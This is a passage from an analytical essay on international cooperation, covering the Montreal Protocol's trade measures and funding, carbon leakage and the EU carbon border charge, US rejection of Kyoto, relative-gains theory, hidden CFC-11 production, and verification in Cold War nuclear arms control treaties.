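The treaty banned imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members from their calculated consumption, so every tonne they sold to a non-member left one tonne less for use at home. Members also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as air conditioners, and to stop importing them from non-members. They would then consider restricting imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which could include televisions and computers. A non-member that obeyed the treaty's limits could be exempt.

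An expert from GATT, the organisation that oversaw world trade rules, told the negotiators that its exception for protecting health would allow such restrictions. He added that a ban on more kinds of goods would be more likely to provoke a challenge. Argentina warned that shutting developing countries out would encourage them to build their own CFC factories.

China and India were best placed to do this, and neither signed in 1987. The rule for developing countries would let them use up to about 570 thousand tonnes a year between them if they joined, based on populations of roughly 1.1 billion and 800 million. That is about three quarters of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the main Western and Japanese companies made in 1986. They would have no limit if they stayed outside.

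McDonald wrote in 1989 that developing countries seemed to be waiting for a firm offer of help with the cost of switching from CFCs. They feared having to buy expensive substitutes from the same few companies that had profited from CFCs. Donor governments, especially the United States, feared that helping to pay for the switch would commit them to much larger payments over climate change.

In London in June 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund, a side payment from industrialised countries to cover the agreed extra costs of complying. They planned to provide $160 million over the first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. The members tried to reassure donors by stating in the amended treaty that the Fund set no precedent for other environmental problems, and recipients by acknowledging that their ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology.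 China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Developing countries pressed for guaranteed access to the new technology, but the industrialised countries rejected compulsory licensing and promised only to help transfer it on fair terms. DuPont, ICI and the other large producers could therefore still decide who would make their CFC substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe count these companies as joint winners from the treaty and small producers, especially those in developing countries, as its main losers.

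## Competitiveness fears and carbon leakage in climate negotiations

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, but carbon dioxide comes from nearly every factory, power station and vehicle. A government that makes emissions expensive therefore raises costs across much of its economy, and companies in countries with weaker rules can take some of its companies' business. Fear of this helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries. It also led the European Union to put a carbon charge on imports.

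### How leakage works

Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions abroad caused by emission cuts at home. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and this adds 15 tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 15%, and world emissions fall by 85 tonnes.

Some leakage comes from industry moving. Carbon costs make domestic steel more expensive, so customers import steel and steelmakers build their next plant abroad. Leakage also happens through fuel prices. When one country burns less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more. New technology can reduce leakage. If carbon costs lead to a cleaner way of making cement and foreign companies copy it, emissions abroad fall, and the leakage rate can be negative.

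The leakage rate measures emissions, not lost business. Suppose a climate policy closes a plant that emits 100 tonnes a year, and a foreign plant takes over all its orders. If the foreign plant emits 60 tonnes to fill them, the leakage rate is 60%. If it emits 130 tonnes, the rate is 130% and the policy has raised world emissions. The workers at the closed plant are equally badly off in both cases.

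### How much leakage there is

Most estimates of leakage come from economic models run before a policy takes effect. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed research on schemes in which governments cap total emissions and companies trade permits. Estimates from 25 modelling studies ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. An older review, *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (Branger and Quirion, 2014), found a typical range of 5% to 25% and a mean of 14%. The newer review includes many models of single sectors, which tend to give higher rates than models of whole economies, so its higher mean does not necessarily show that leakage has got worse.

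Leakage depends heavily on how many countries take part. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates a rate of about 70% for a carbon tax in Denmark alone, which it attributes to EU climate policy. Denmark shares an emissions cap with the rest of the EU, so companies elsewhere can use permits that Danish companies no longer need. Chen and colleagues found that covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the estimated rate by almost five percentage points. In one model they cite, leakage from lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort. Even a government that cares only about the climate would therefore want China in the agreement.

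Studies of permit schemes after their introduction have mostly found less leakage than the models predicted. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no statistically significant effect. But four studies of investment found that companies moved some investment away from regulated areas, especially in industries whose plants are easy to relocate.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because most of the trade studies cover years in which the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits. They cannot show what would happen if those industries paid for every tonne. Leakage may also appear first in investment, because a steelmaker will usually keep running an existing plant but build the next one elsewhere. However, China's trial schemes lost some investment at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne, so the price alone does not explain much.

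### Byrd–Hagel and Kyoto

The 1992 UN climate convention separated industrialised countries from developing ones, and in 1995 its members agreed to negotiate new limits for the industrialised countries only. The US Senate objected in July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference. Its resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), is usually called the Byrd–Hagel resolution after its main sponsors, Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions without "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

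The resolution was not binding, but it passed 95 to 0 in the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. Its environmental reason was that developing countries' emissions were growing quickly and could overtake those of rich countries by 2015. Its economic reason was that unequal treatment could lead to job losses in the United States and put the country at a disadvantage in trade. The resolution listed China alongside Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea, and did not mention military power.

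American negotiators at Kyoto agreed anyway to cut US emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012, although in 1998 the economist Barrett gave a projection that emissions would be 4% above that level by 2000. The United States chose this target itself. *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance* recounts that industrialised countries wrote down their own targets in the final hours and handed them to the secretariat without further negotiation.

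Hovi, Sprinz and Bang interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about three possible explanations of why the Clinton administration agreed to a treaty that the Senate had already opposed. The first is that delegations thought the Senate was bluffing, and the second is that the Europeans preferred a more ambitious treaty without the United States. The third, which had the most support, is that the administration had given up on ratification and wanted a treaty that would make it look committed to the climate.

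President Clinton said he would not send the treaty to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by important developing countries, and he never sent it. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemption of China and India and the harm to the American economy. Australia also refused to ratify it at the time. The United States and Australia both gave cost as a principal concern, according to Aldy, Baron and Tubiana's *Addressing cost* (2003).

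China continued to defend its exemption, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the warming so far and still emitted more per person. This became much harder to argue after China's emissions passed those of the United States around 2006. The 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a binding treaty. The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced the fixed division with targets that each country set for itself. This met part of the Senate's demand, although no country had to meet its target.

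The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. President Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered the country out of the 1992 convention, which it had stayed in even while rejecting Kyoto.

### Europe's carbon charge on imports

The EU has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and companies need a permit for each tonne they emit. It gave many permits free to industries that might otherwise move abroad. Free permits help these companies compete at home and in export markets. But in *The Economics of Carbon Leakage Mitigation Policies*, Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli (2024) found in a trade model that free permits also attract more carbon-intensive producers.

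The EU is replacing free emissions permits for its producers with a carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the EU created the charge to protect its producers against competitors with lower carbon costs. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making their goods, at a price tied to that of EU permits. For example, if permits cost €80 per tonne of emissions and making a tonne of imported steel emitted two tonnes, the full charge would be €160. If the foreign steelmaker had already paid a carbon price of €10 per tonne of emissions, the charge would fall to €140. Importers pay only a small part of this at first, because EU steelmakers still receive most of their permits free. The EU plans to phase out the free permits by 2034 and raise the charge as it does so.

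The EU's carbon border charge covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. It applies to goods imported since January 2026, but importers cannot buy certificates until 1 February 2027, according to *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026).

Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, list three reasons policymakers give for carbon border charges: to keep domestic producers competitive, to reduce leakage and to encourage other countries to tax carbon. The EU's charge can keep its producers competitive only within the EU. A European steelmaker that exports to Egypt still pays for its emissions, while its competitors there may not. The charge also does nothing about leakage through fuel prices. Branger and Quirion found that border charges reduce estimated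 leakage by about six percentage points, and Chen and colleagues found a reduction of about eight, so a good deal of leakage would remain.

Another gap is in goods made from steel and aluminium. A European manufacturer of steel parts pays more for its steel, but a foreign competitor could sell finished parts in the EU without paying the charge. On 1 December 2026 the EU's member governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this should raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. To qualify, a product must have carbon costs of at least 5% of its total cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and its production must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon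 emissions border levy* (2026) notes that the agreement also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". The member governments and Parliament still had to adopt the agreement formally.

Many countries see the charge as disguised protectionism, according to Bown and Clausing (2024). Russia has taken the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which set up a panel in September 2026. Russia also objects to the free permits, according to *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026). The EU decides which industries get them partly by how much they trade, including exports, and Russia argues that this makes the permits an illegal export subsidy.

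The United States calls the EU's carbon border charge discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026). The US trade representative is considering whether the charge and its expansion harm American producers, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*.

India has also objected, but it negotiated a separate annex on the charge in its trade agreement with the EU, which the two sides had yet to sign in July 2026. According to The Pioneer's *India-EU pact builds safety net against carbon tax* (2026), the two sides can discuss deducting the carbon price that Indian companies pay at home, and the EU must offer India any flexibility it gives another country. Without that guarantee, India's exporters would risk falling behind those of a country with a better deal. This concern is about relative treatment and has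 little to do with military power.

Other countries are adapting to the EU's carbon border charge. In November 2026 the EU set rules for deducting foreign carbon prices from the charge, and these explicitly cover Turkey's new permit scheme (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). A country that prices carbon can now keep revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. Norway and Iceland will apply the charge to their own imports from 2027 (Silva 2026, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027*). Kyoto gave countries no comparable incentive, whereas the Montreal Protocol had banned CFC imports from non-members.

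### Free-riding, lobbying and fear of a rival

A government may object to China's exemption from a climate treaty from any of three motives, and each would lead it to make different demands.

| Motive | Whose conduct matters most | What would satisfy the government |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding: others benefit from its cuts without making their own | Any large emitter | The other emitters cut too |
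| Lobbying by exposed industries | Any foreign competitor, including allies | Free permits, tariffs or a border charge |
| Fear of a rival state's rise | The rival | The rival bears a similar burden |

Only the last of these requires a concern for relative gains. Suppose a treaty would spare the United States and China climate damage worth 5 each, while American cuts cost 3 and China makes none. The United States would gain 2 and China 5. Under Grieco's formula, the treaty is worth 2 − 3k to the United States, where k is its sensitivity to the gap in gains, so it refuses if k is above ⅔. If the cuts cost 6 instead, the United States would lose 1 and refuse even if k were zero. The senators who backed Byrd–Hagel said they feared serious economic harm, which is closer to the second case.

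Vezirgiannidou's *The Kyoto Agreement and the pursuit of relative gains* (2008) applied the realist argument to the treaty, and Frank Grundig has compared climate with ozone and trade to test the same idea. Statements by American presidents offer some support for it. Bush singled out China and India, and Trump, announcing the first withdrawal from Paris in 2017, argued that the agreement was mainly about giving other countries a financial advantage over the United States.

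But China was also a huge emitter and a major industrial competitor, so a president with any of the three motives would have singled it out. Cases in which the motives lead to different behaviour are more useful. The Byrd–Hagel resolution demanded commitments from South Korea, an ally that hosted American troops, as well as from China. Australia gave the same main reason for rejecting Kyoto as the United States, although it was not competing with China for military leadership.

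The timing also fits the realist argument poorly. In a master's dissertation, *Understanding the problem of relative gains in international climate change negotiations*, Orgland (2020) argues that relative gains explain the weakness of both Kyoto and Paris and will matter more as the American lead shrinks. Yet the United States joined Paris when China was far stronger than it had been in 1997. A realist could reply that China also had to set a target under Paris. But this does not explain why the United States then left, rejoined and again left the same agreement. Those changes followed elections, while China's power grew throughout.

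The evidence supports economic motives better than fear of China's rise. In the United States, concern about free-riding and the interests of industries exposed to foreign competition both played a part, and it is hard to say which mattered more because the Senate's resolution combined them. In Europe, the industries' interests seem to have mattered more than free-riding. The EU kept its emissions cap for two decades without waiting for China or the United States to adopt one, but it protected its exposed industries with free permits and later a border charge. That charge applies to steel from American allies as well as from China.

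Governments may have better reason to fear a rival now than they had in 1997. *In the Vortex of Great Power Competition* (Mehling 2025) argues that efforts on climate change are heading for conflict with great-power politics, especially where climate policy meets trade. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so a country that cuts its emissions quickly may come to depend on Chinese suppliers. A Chinese promise of deeper cuts would not reassure a government worried about this, because Chinese companies could profit from supplying the equipment for both countries.

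## Does the ozone regime's success confirm the claim?

A rival gains little military strength from being allowed to emit more CFCs or carbon dioxide. Yet governments agreed to end almost all CFC production and have never agreed on anything comparable for carbon dioxide. The ozone agreement must have had some other advantage, which may explain its success better than the claim about security does.

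The claim fairly clearly implies that states should have agreed to deep cuts in CFCs and kept to them. CFCs have little military value, so governments should not have minded much if a rival could make more of them. A country that gave up CFCs while another cheated would lose some sales and a little ozone, and could put up with that for years. A few large companies made most of the supply, so other countries should have noticed cheating quickly.

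The ozone case would have counted against the claim if a government had refused to sign because its military rival would gain, or because it feared being the only one to comply. It would also have counted against the claim if the treaty had hardly changed what anyone did. If cheating stayed hidden for years and the regime survived, monitoring would seem to matter less than Lipson thought.

Fear of a military rival's gains did not stop the ozone treaty, and the United States even accepted extra production for the Soviet Union. But governments could have had other reasons to cooperate.

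### What the United States expected to gain

The treaty was a good deal for the United States almost regardless of what other countries did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) gives the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of American costs and benefits in billions of 1985 dollars, citing the economist Scott Barrett.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
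| Only the United States does | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The benefits came mainly from better health. The agency expected more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 if CFCs were halved.

These estimates extend very far into the future. The agency expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, and 49% if only the United States acted, so acting alone would mostly have postponed the damage. A 1997 Canadian study, which stopped at 2060, led to an estimate of only 333,500 avoided deaths worldwide. Still, American cuts would have been a loss only if the agency had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of more than 65.

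Officials took such estimates seriously. The Office of Management and Budget was sceptical of strong controls, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted them. According to Sunstein, the dispute ended after the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even by industry's estimate. Daniel Magraw, commenting on the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, argues that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. He may be right, but Sunstein's explanation requires only that officials believed the results.

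On these figures, the United States would have been $1,352 billion better off complying alone than with no controls. It was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma and did not need to trust other states to comply.

This explanation only partly conflicts with Lipson's. A state that profits from complying alone does not lose by complying when others cheat, which is an extreme case of the condition Lipson considers favourable to cooperation. But it also has no need to monitor others before it acts, so the American decision cannot show how much monitoring matters to a state that would lose by complying when others cheat.

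It also fits other countries less well. The European Community at first wanted only a freeze. Developing countries wanted payment, and Sunstein suggests that some had less to gain because skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people. The United States needed their cooperation because a treaty with wide membership would give it more than two and a half times the benefits of acting alone.

### Substitutes, producers and trade measures

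Replacing CFCs was also cheap. American consumers had cut their demand for aerosols by more than half before the government banned most of them, and innovation later made the treaty cost less than forecast. Only a few producers had to be won over, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes as novel.

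These advantages might have produced an agreement even among governments that cared a lot about their rivals' gains. They are also hard to separate from the conditions in the claim. Having few producers, for example, should make cheating easier to notice, as Lipson's argument requires, but it also lets a government win over an industry by satisfying a few companies.

Comparing the treaty's treatment of halons and CFCs comes closer to isolating the effect of military value. Halons, which are chemically related to CFCs, put out fires in tanks and military aircraft as well as in computer rooms. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFCs but only to freeze halons, as the claim would suggest. In 1992, however, they brought both phase-outs forward, and industrialised countries had to stop making halons for most uses by 1994, two years before CFCs. Military use therefore did not prevent a ban on production,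 although armed forces gave up less than the dates imply because they could go on using stored and recycled halons.

### Ozone beside climate and trade

Frank Grundig compared cooperation on climate, ozone and trade in *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains* (2006). His argument is about goods that states cannot exclude others from. Two countries can keep most of the benefits of a trade deal to themselves, but they cannot stop a rival from benefiting from a thicker ozone layer or a cooler climate.

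In Snidal's model, adding countries diluted a state's concern about its rivals, but it does not do so here because the added countries all benefit. Concern about relative gains should therefore obstruct climate agreements more than trade agreements, and states have cooperated more on trade.

Ozone fits this pattern badly. Every country benefits from the ozone layer, just as every country benefits from a stable climate, yet the ozone negotiations succeeded. The cost of the cuts can account for the difference. Suppose that a state's cuts cost it c and bring a benefit of b to itself and to each of its rivals. If r is the weight it puts on its rivals' gains, it makes the cuts when b − c > rb, which means

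c/b < 1 − r.

By the American estimates for acting alone, c/b is 21/1,373, or about 1.5%. The United States would have refused only if r had been above 0.985, or k above about 64 in Grieco's formula. In the climate example, cuts cost 3 and bring benefits of 5, so c/b is 60% and a state refuses if k is above ⅔.

A government that worried a great deal about its rivals' gains would have made the same choice on ozone as one that ignored them. The American decision is therefore almost no evidence of how much the United States cared about those gains.

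### How much the treaty changed

States may also have promised little more on ozone than they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this as a general objection to judging treaties by how well states obey them. Other scholars had concluded that enforcement matters little, because they found that states mostly comply even though they seldom punish one another for breaches. Downs and colleagues answered that states choose which treaties to sign, so they may comply because those treaties require little change. They compare the other scholars to a school board member who hears few wrong notes after a cut in rehearsals and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

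They argue that the important measure is the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

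Downs and colleagues counted the Montreal Protocol as shallow because countries had made most of their cuts before ratifying it. They relied partly on early work by the economists Murdoch and Sandler, whose 1997 paper *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* found that cuts in the late 1980s were consistent with each country pursuing its own interest, with richer countries cutting more.

That finding rests on disputed data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, pointed out that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to the United Nations. The estimation method may itself have produced the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (2009) that policymakers at the time could respond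 only to the figures they had. This is a reasonable point about what each government believed the others were doing, but it can't show that a country had made the cuts itself.

*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Even cuts made before ratification could be effects of the negotiations, because a company that expects a ban will stop investing in the product before the ban begins.

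The treaty was probably shallow for some countries and deep for others. Halving CFCs was close to what the United States had reason to do alone. Countries whose use was still growing gave up far more when they agreed to phase CFCs out, and the evidence of voluntary cuts from the late 1980s does not cover them. They joined after other governments had offered them money and extra time and had threatened to restrict their trade.

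The regime has been more lenient with members that break the rules. According to the World Bank, its procedure mainly helps them return to compliance and suspends their treaty rights only in extreme cases. Low military value was not enough to secure deep cooperation on ozone, and the combination of payments and trade restrictions still fits Downs and colleagues' view that such cooperation needs strong incentives.

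### The hidden CFC-11

The treaty banned almost all remaining CFC production worldwide from 2010. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that someone was apparently still producing CFC-11.

CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, and natural processes remove 2% of it each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). Its concentration should therefore have kept falling at a predictable rate, but the fall had slowed since 2013, according to Rigby's *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*. Montzka and colleagues used air measurements from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to calculate that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, or roughly a quarter, although countries reported almost no production. Changes in the upper atmosphere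 might account for up to half of the apparent rise.

The rise in emissions was made public about six years after it began. Official reports had not revealed it because they list only the production that governments know of and choose to declare. Global air measurements could not identify who was responsible, though NOAA's scientists suspected a source in eastern Asia, according to EcoWatch. In 2019, other researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the rise to eastern China. Global emissions fell sharply that year.

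The cheating did other countries little harm. EFCTC, a European industry body, estimated that the extra emissions added about 1% to the chlorine in the ozone layer and would not significantly affect its recovery even if they continued. NOAA expected minor damage if the emissions stopped soon but a substantial delay in recovery if they continued, according to its release in Technology Networks' *Emissions of an ozone destroying chemical are rising again*. EFCTC has a motive to play down the problem, but both organizations agreed that a short episode would do little damage.

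The claim therefore overstated how easily others could see cheating. Six years is also the longest lag at which the threat of retaliation could still deter cheating in the first example of the repeated game, where the temptation to cheat was modest. Yet the regime survived, and no government responded by making CFCs again, which would have harmed its own citizens.

Slow detection was tolerable because each year of cheating did little damage, whereas six years of hidden missile production could decide a war. The episode supports Lipson's point about the loss from being exploited better than his point about monitoring. It suggests that how fast a state needs to detect cheating depends on how much it loses before it does.

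### How far one success can take the argument

A correct prediction supports a theory only if the result would have been less likely had the theory been false. Suppose the ozone regime had a 90% chance of success if the claim is right, and an 85% chance if it is wrong, because of cheap substitutes, American self-interest and its other advantages. Someone who initially thought the claim 50% likely should then think it 51% likely after seeing the regime succeed. These percentages are invented, but the regime had so many advantages that its success is only weak evidence for the claim.

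Comparisons between treaties are more informative. *Environmental cooperation* (Sandler, 2017) compares Montreal with Kyoto, and two regional air pollution treaties with each other. States did better under the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur than under the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides. Military value explains neither difference well, because none of these agreements restricted anything of much use to a rival's army.

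The United States and Britain also changed sides between ozone and climate. The United States pushed hardest for the Montreal Protocol but rejected Kyoto, while Britain resisted strong controls on CFCs but later favoured them on greenhouse gases. Sunstein explains both reversals by the costs and benefits each government expected.

Fear of a rival's gains does not explain the American reversal well. The United States signed the Montreal Protocol during the Cold War, when a rival had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at it, and turned against Kyoto when it had no military equal. If that fear had been decisive, the United States should have opposed Montreal and supported Kyoto.

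## How Cold War rivals reached security agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons as well as on CFCs, even though they aimed these weapons at each other. If security cooperation is as hard as realists and Lipson thought, the nuclear agreements need explaining. Their terms had to keep either side from gaining a usable military lead and make dangerous cheating either detectable or pointless.

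| Agreement | Limits | How the two sides were equal | Checking | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline Agreement, 1963 | None | One terminal each | None needed | All weapons |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Same ban | Each side's own instruments | Underground tests |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Five-year freeze on missile launchers | Unequal numbers, offset by weapons left out | Satellites | Bombers, warheads per missile, mobile land-based missiles |
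| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, with 100 launchers at each | Same numbers | Satellites | Defences against aircraft and short-range missiles |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Both went to zero | Satellites and inspectors | Missiles on ships and aircraft, British and French missiles |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 counted warheads each | Same ceilings | Satellites, shared data and inspectors | Sea-launched cruise missiles, short-range weapons, stored warheads |

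### Agreements without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, a teleprinter link between their governments, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The hotline gave neither side a lead, and neither could gain by cheating, because a government that ignored it would only make an accidental war more likely. Chris McGuire, the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration, notes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear talks between the two countries had produced nothing substantive before the crisis. In an interview with Sebastian Mallaby, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he adds that the Americans also cooperated quietly with Moscow on locks that stop a thief from arming a stolen nuclear weapon.

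Banning nuclear tests took much longer. Negotiators worked on a ban for eight years and had great trouble agreeing on how to check for underground tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. Instruments could detect the shock of an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, recounts that in December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, indicated that he might accept two or three inspections a year. The Americans eventually lowered their demand to seven, and the Soviet side refused, according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

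The United States and the Soviet Union got around the problem of inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Open-air tests scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect, so nobody needed inspectors to detect them. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but stopped insisting on a complete ban, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes. The two governments and Britain signed the partial ban a month later.

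The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1963. Both could still accept the Partial Test Ban Treaty that year because it restricted them little. They had already tested many weapons and could keep testing underground.

The ban may also have appealed to them because of its effect on other countries. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. China had not yet tested a bomb, and any newcomer that joined the treaty would have had to do all its testing underground. Two rivals can both make relative gains if they stay level with each other while making it harder for others to catch up. China and France refused to join.

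By 1972 both sides had satellites that could count missile silos, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements that relied on those satellites. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers at existing levels, which left the Soviet Union with 38% more than the United States. The United States had 1,054 silos on land and 656 launch tubes on submarines, and the Soviet Union had 1,618 and 740, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

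SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the Americans had a significant lead, as McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. It did not limit bombers either. If the United States had compared only launchers, it should have refused the agreement. Many senators still disliked the launcher gap, and Congress asked the president to seek a later treaty without one, which led to equal ceilings in SALT II.

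Negotiators also had to stop each side from evading the freeze by improving the missiles it kept. The *Interim Agreement* barred converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones such as the Soviet SS-9. The delegations agreed that a modernised silo could be at most 10–15% larger, but could not agree on which missiles counted as heavy. The Americans wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles, which would be hard to check, but dropped the proposal when the Soviet side objected. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Either could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

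The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. Each country deterred the other through its ability to strike back after an attack, so a country that could shoot down most of the retaliating missiles might risk attacking first. *SALT Treaties* explains that the treaty allowed each side two defended sites, and that a 1974 protocol cut this to one. The original two sites, one around the capital and one around missile silos, had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, which made it harder to join them into a national defence.

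Neither side gave up much hope of victory by accepting this. McGuire writes that the United States had better technology and the Soviet Union had deployed more, but that the Americans expected the Soviets to overwhelm any defence with extra missiles, which were comparatively cheap. The Americans may still have wanted to come out ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. A government that cares about relative gains can be keen to sign an agreement if it thinks the terms favour it.

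### Inspecting missiles and factories

Satellites were much less useful for checking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, because the missiles it covered were small and sat on vehicles that could move at night. A complete ban made checking easier, since a single missile found anywhere would be a breach. According to McGuire, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. McGuire considers the treaty heavily favourable to the Americans because it left out missiles on ships and aircraft, where they were ahead.

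In return for the Soviet Union's larger sacrifice, the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Cuomo (2018) credits the missiles' deployment with bringing the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to the negotiating table.

Inspectors visited bases, watched soldiers destroy missiles and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. The Soviet factory also made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked the same as the banned SS-20's. So American engineers built a scanner that measured the second stage of each missile leaving the factory. Inspectors could then tell the two missiles apart without learning the SS-25's technical details.

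The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) extended inspections to long-range weapons. It set equal ceilings for both sides, but its rules accounted for differences between the arsenals. The Soviet Union had to halve its force of 308 heavy missiles, which had no American equivalent. A bomber without cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried, which favoured the United States because it relied more on bombers. The two sides also shared data from missile flight tests and covered sea-launched cruise missiles, which are easy to hide on ships, in separate declarations.

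### When inspection reveals too much

Rivals seldom let inspectors in, even though inspectors can expose cheating. Lipson noted that neither superpower would allow inspections to check SALT II. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why. An inspector who searches a base for banned missiles also learns about its layout and weaknesses, which would help an attacker. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so two states cannot make a deal that would benefit both.

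In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches it. If we ignore the small discount for time, the first state will keep its word only if

(q + (1 − q)d)S ≥ qG − k.

In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability q, and the other state detects a failed attempt with probability d. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. The arming state loses this reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the other state detects the attempt. G is how much better off the arming state is with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is what it gives up by trying.

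Suppose q is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. The chance of detection, d, then has to be at least one third if G is 50 and at least two thirds if G is 80. Suppose also that inspections with more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking. The two states can then make a deal when G is 50 but not when it is 80.

If inspections revealed only cheating, the two rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could inspect as much as they needed to. So a long delay in detecting cheating is partly the rivals' own choice. The model also brings relative gains back into Lipson's argument, because inspecting the other side gives a state a military advantage even if nobody cheats.

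Coe and Vaynman test this on three sets of cases. One is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the programmes, but that office also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and had reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think full inspections would have prevented the war, but this is less certain because Washington was also trying to remove Saddam.

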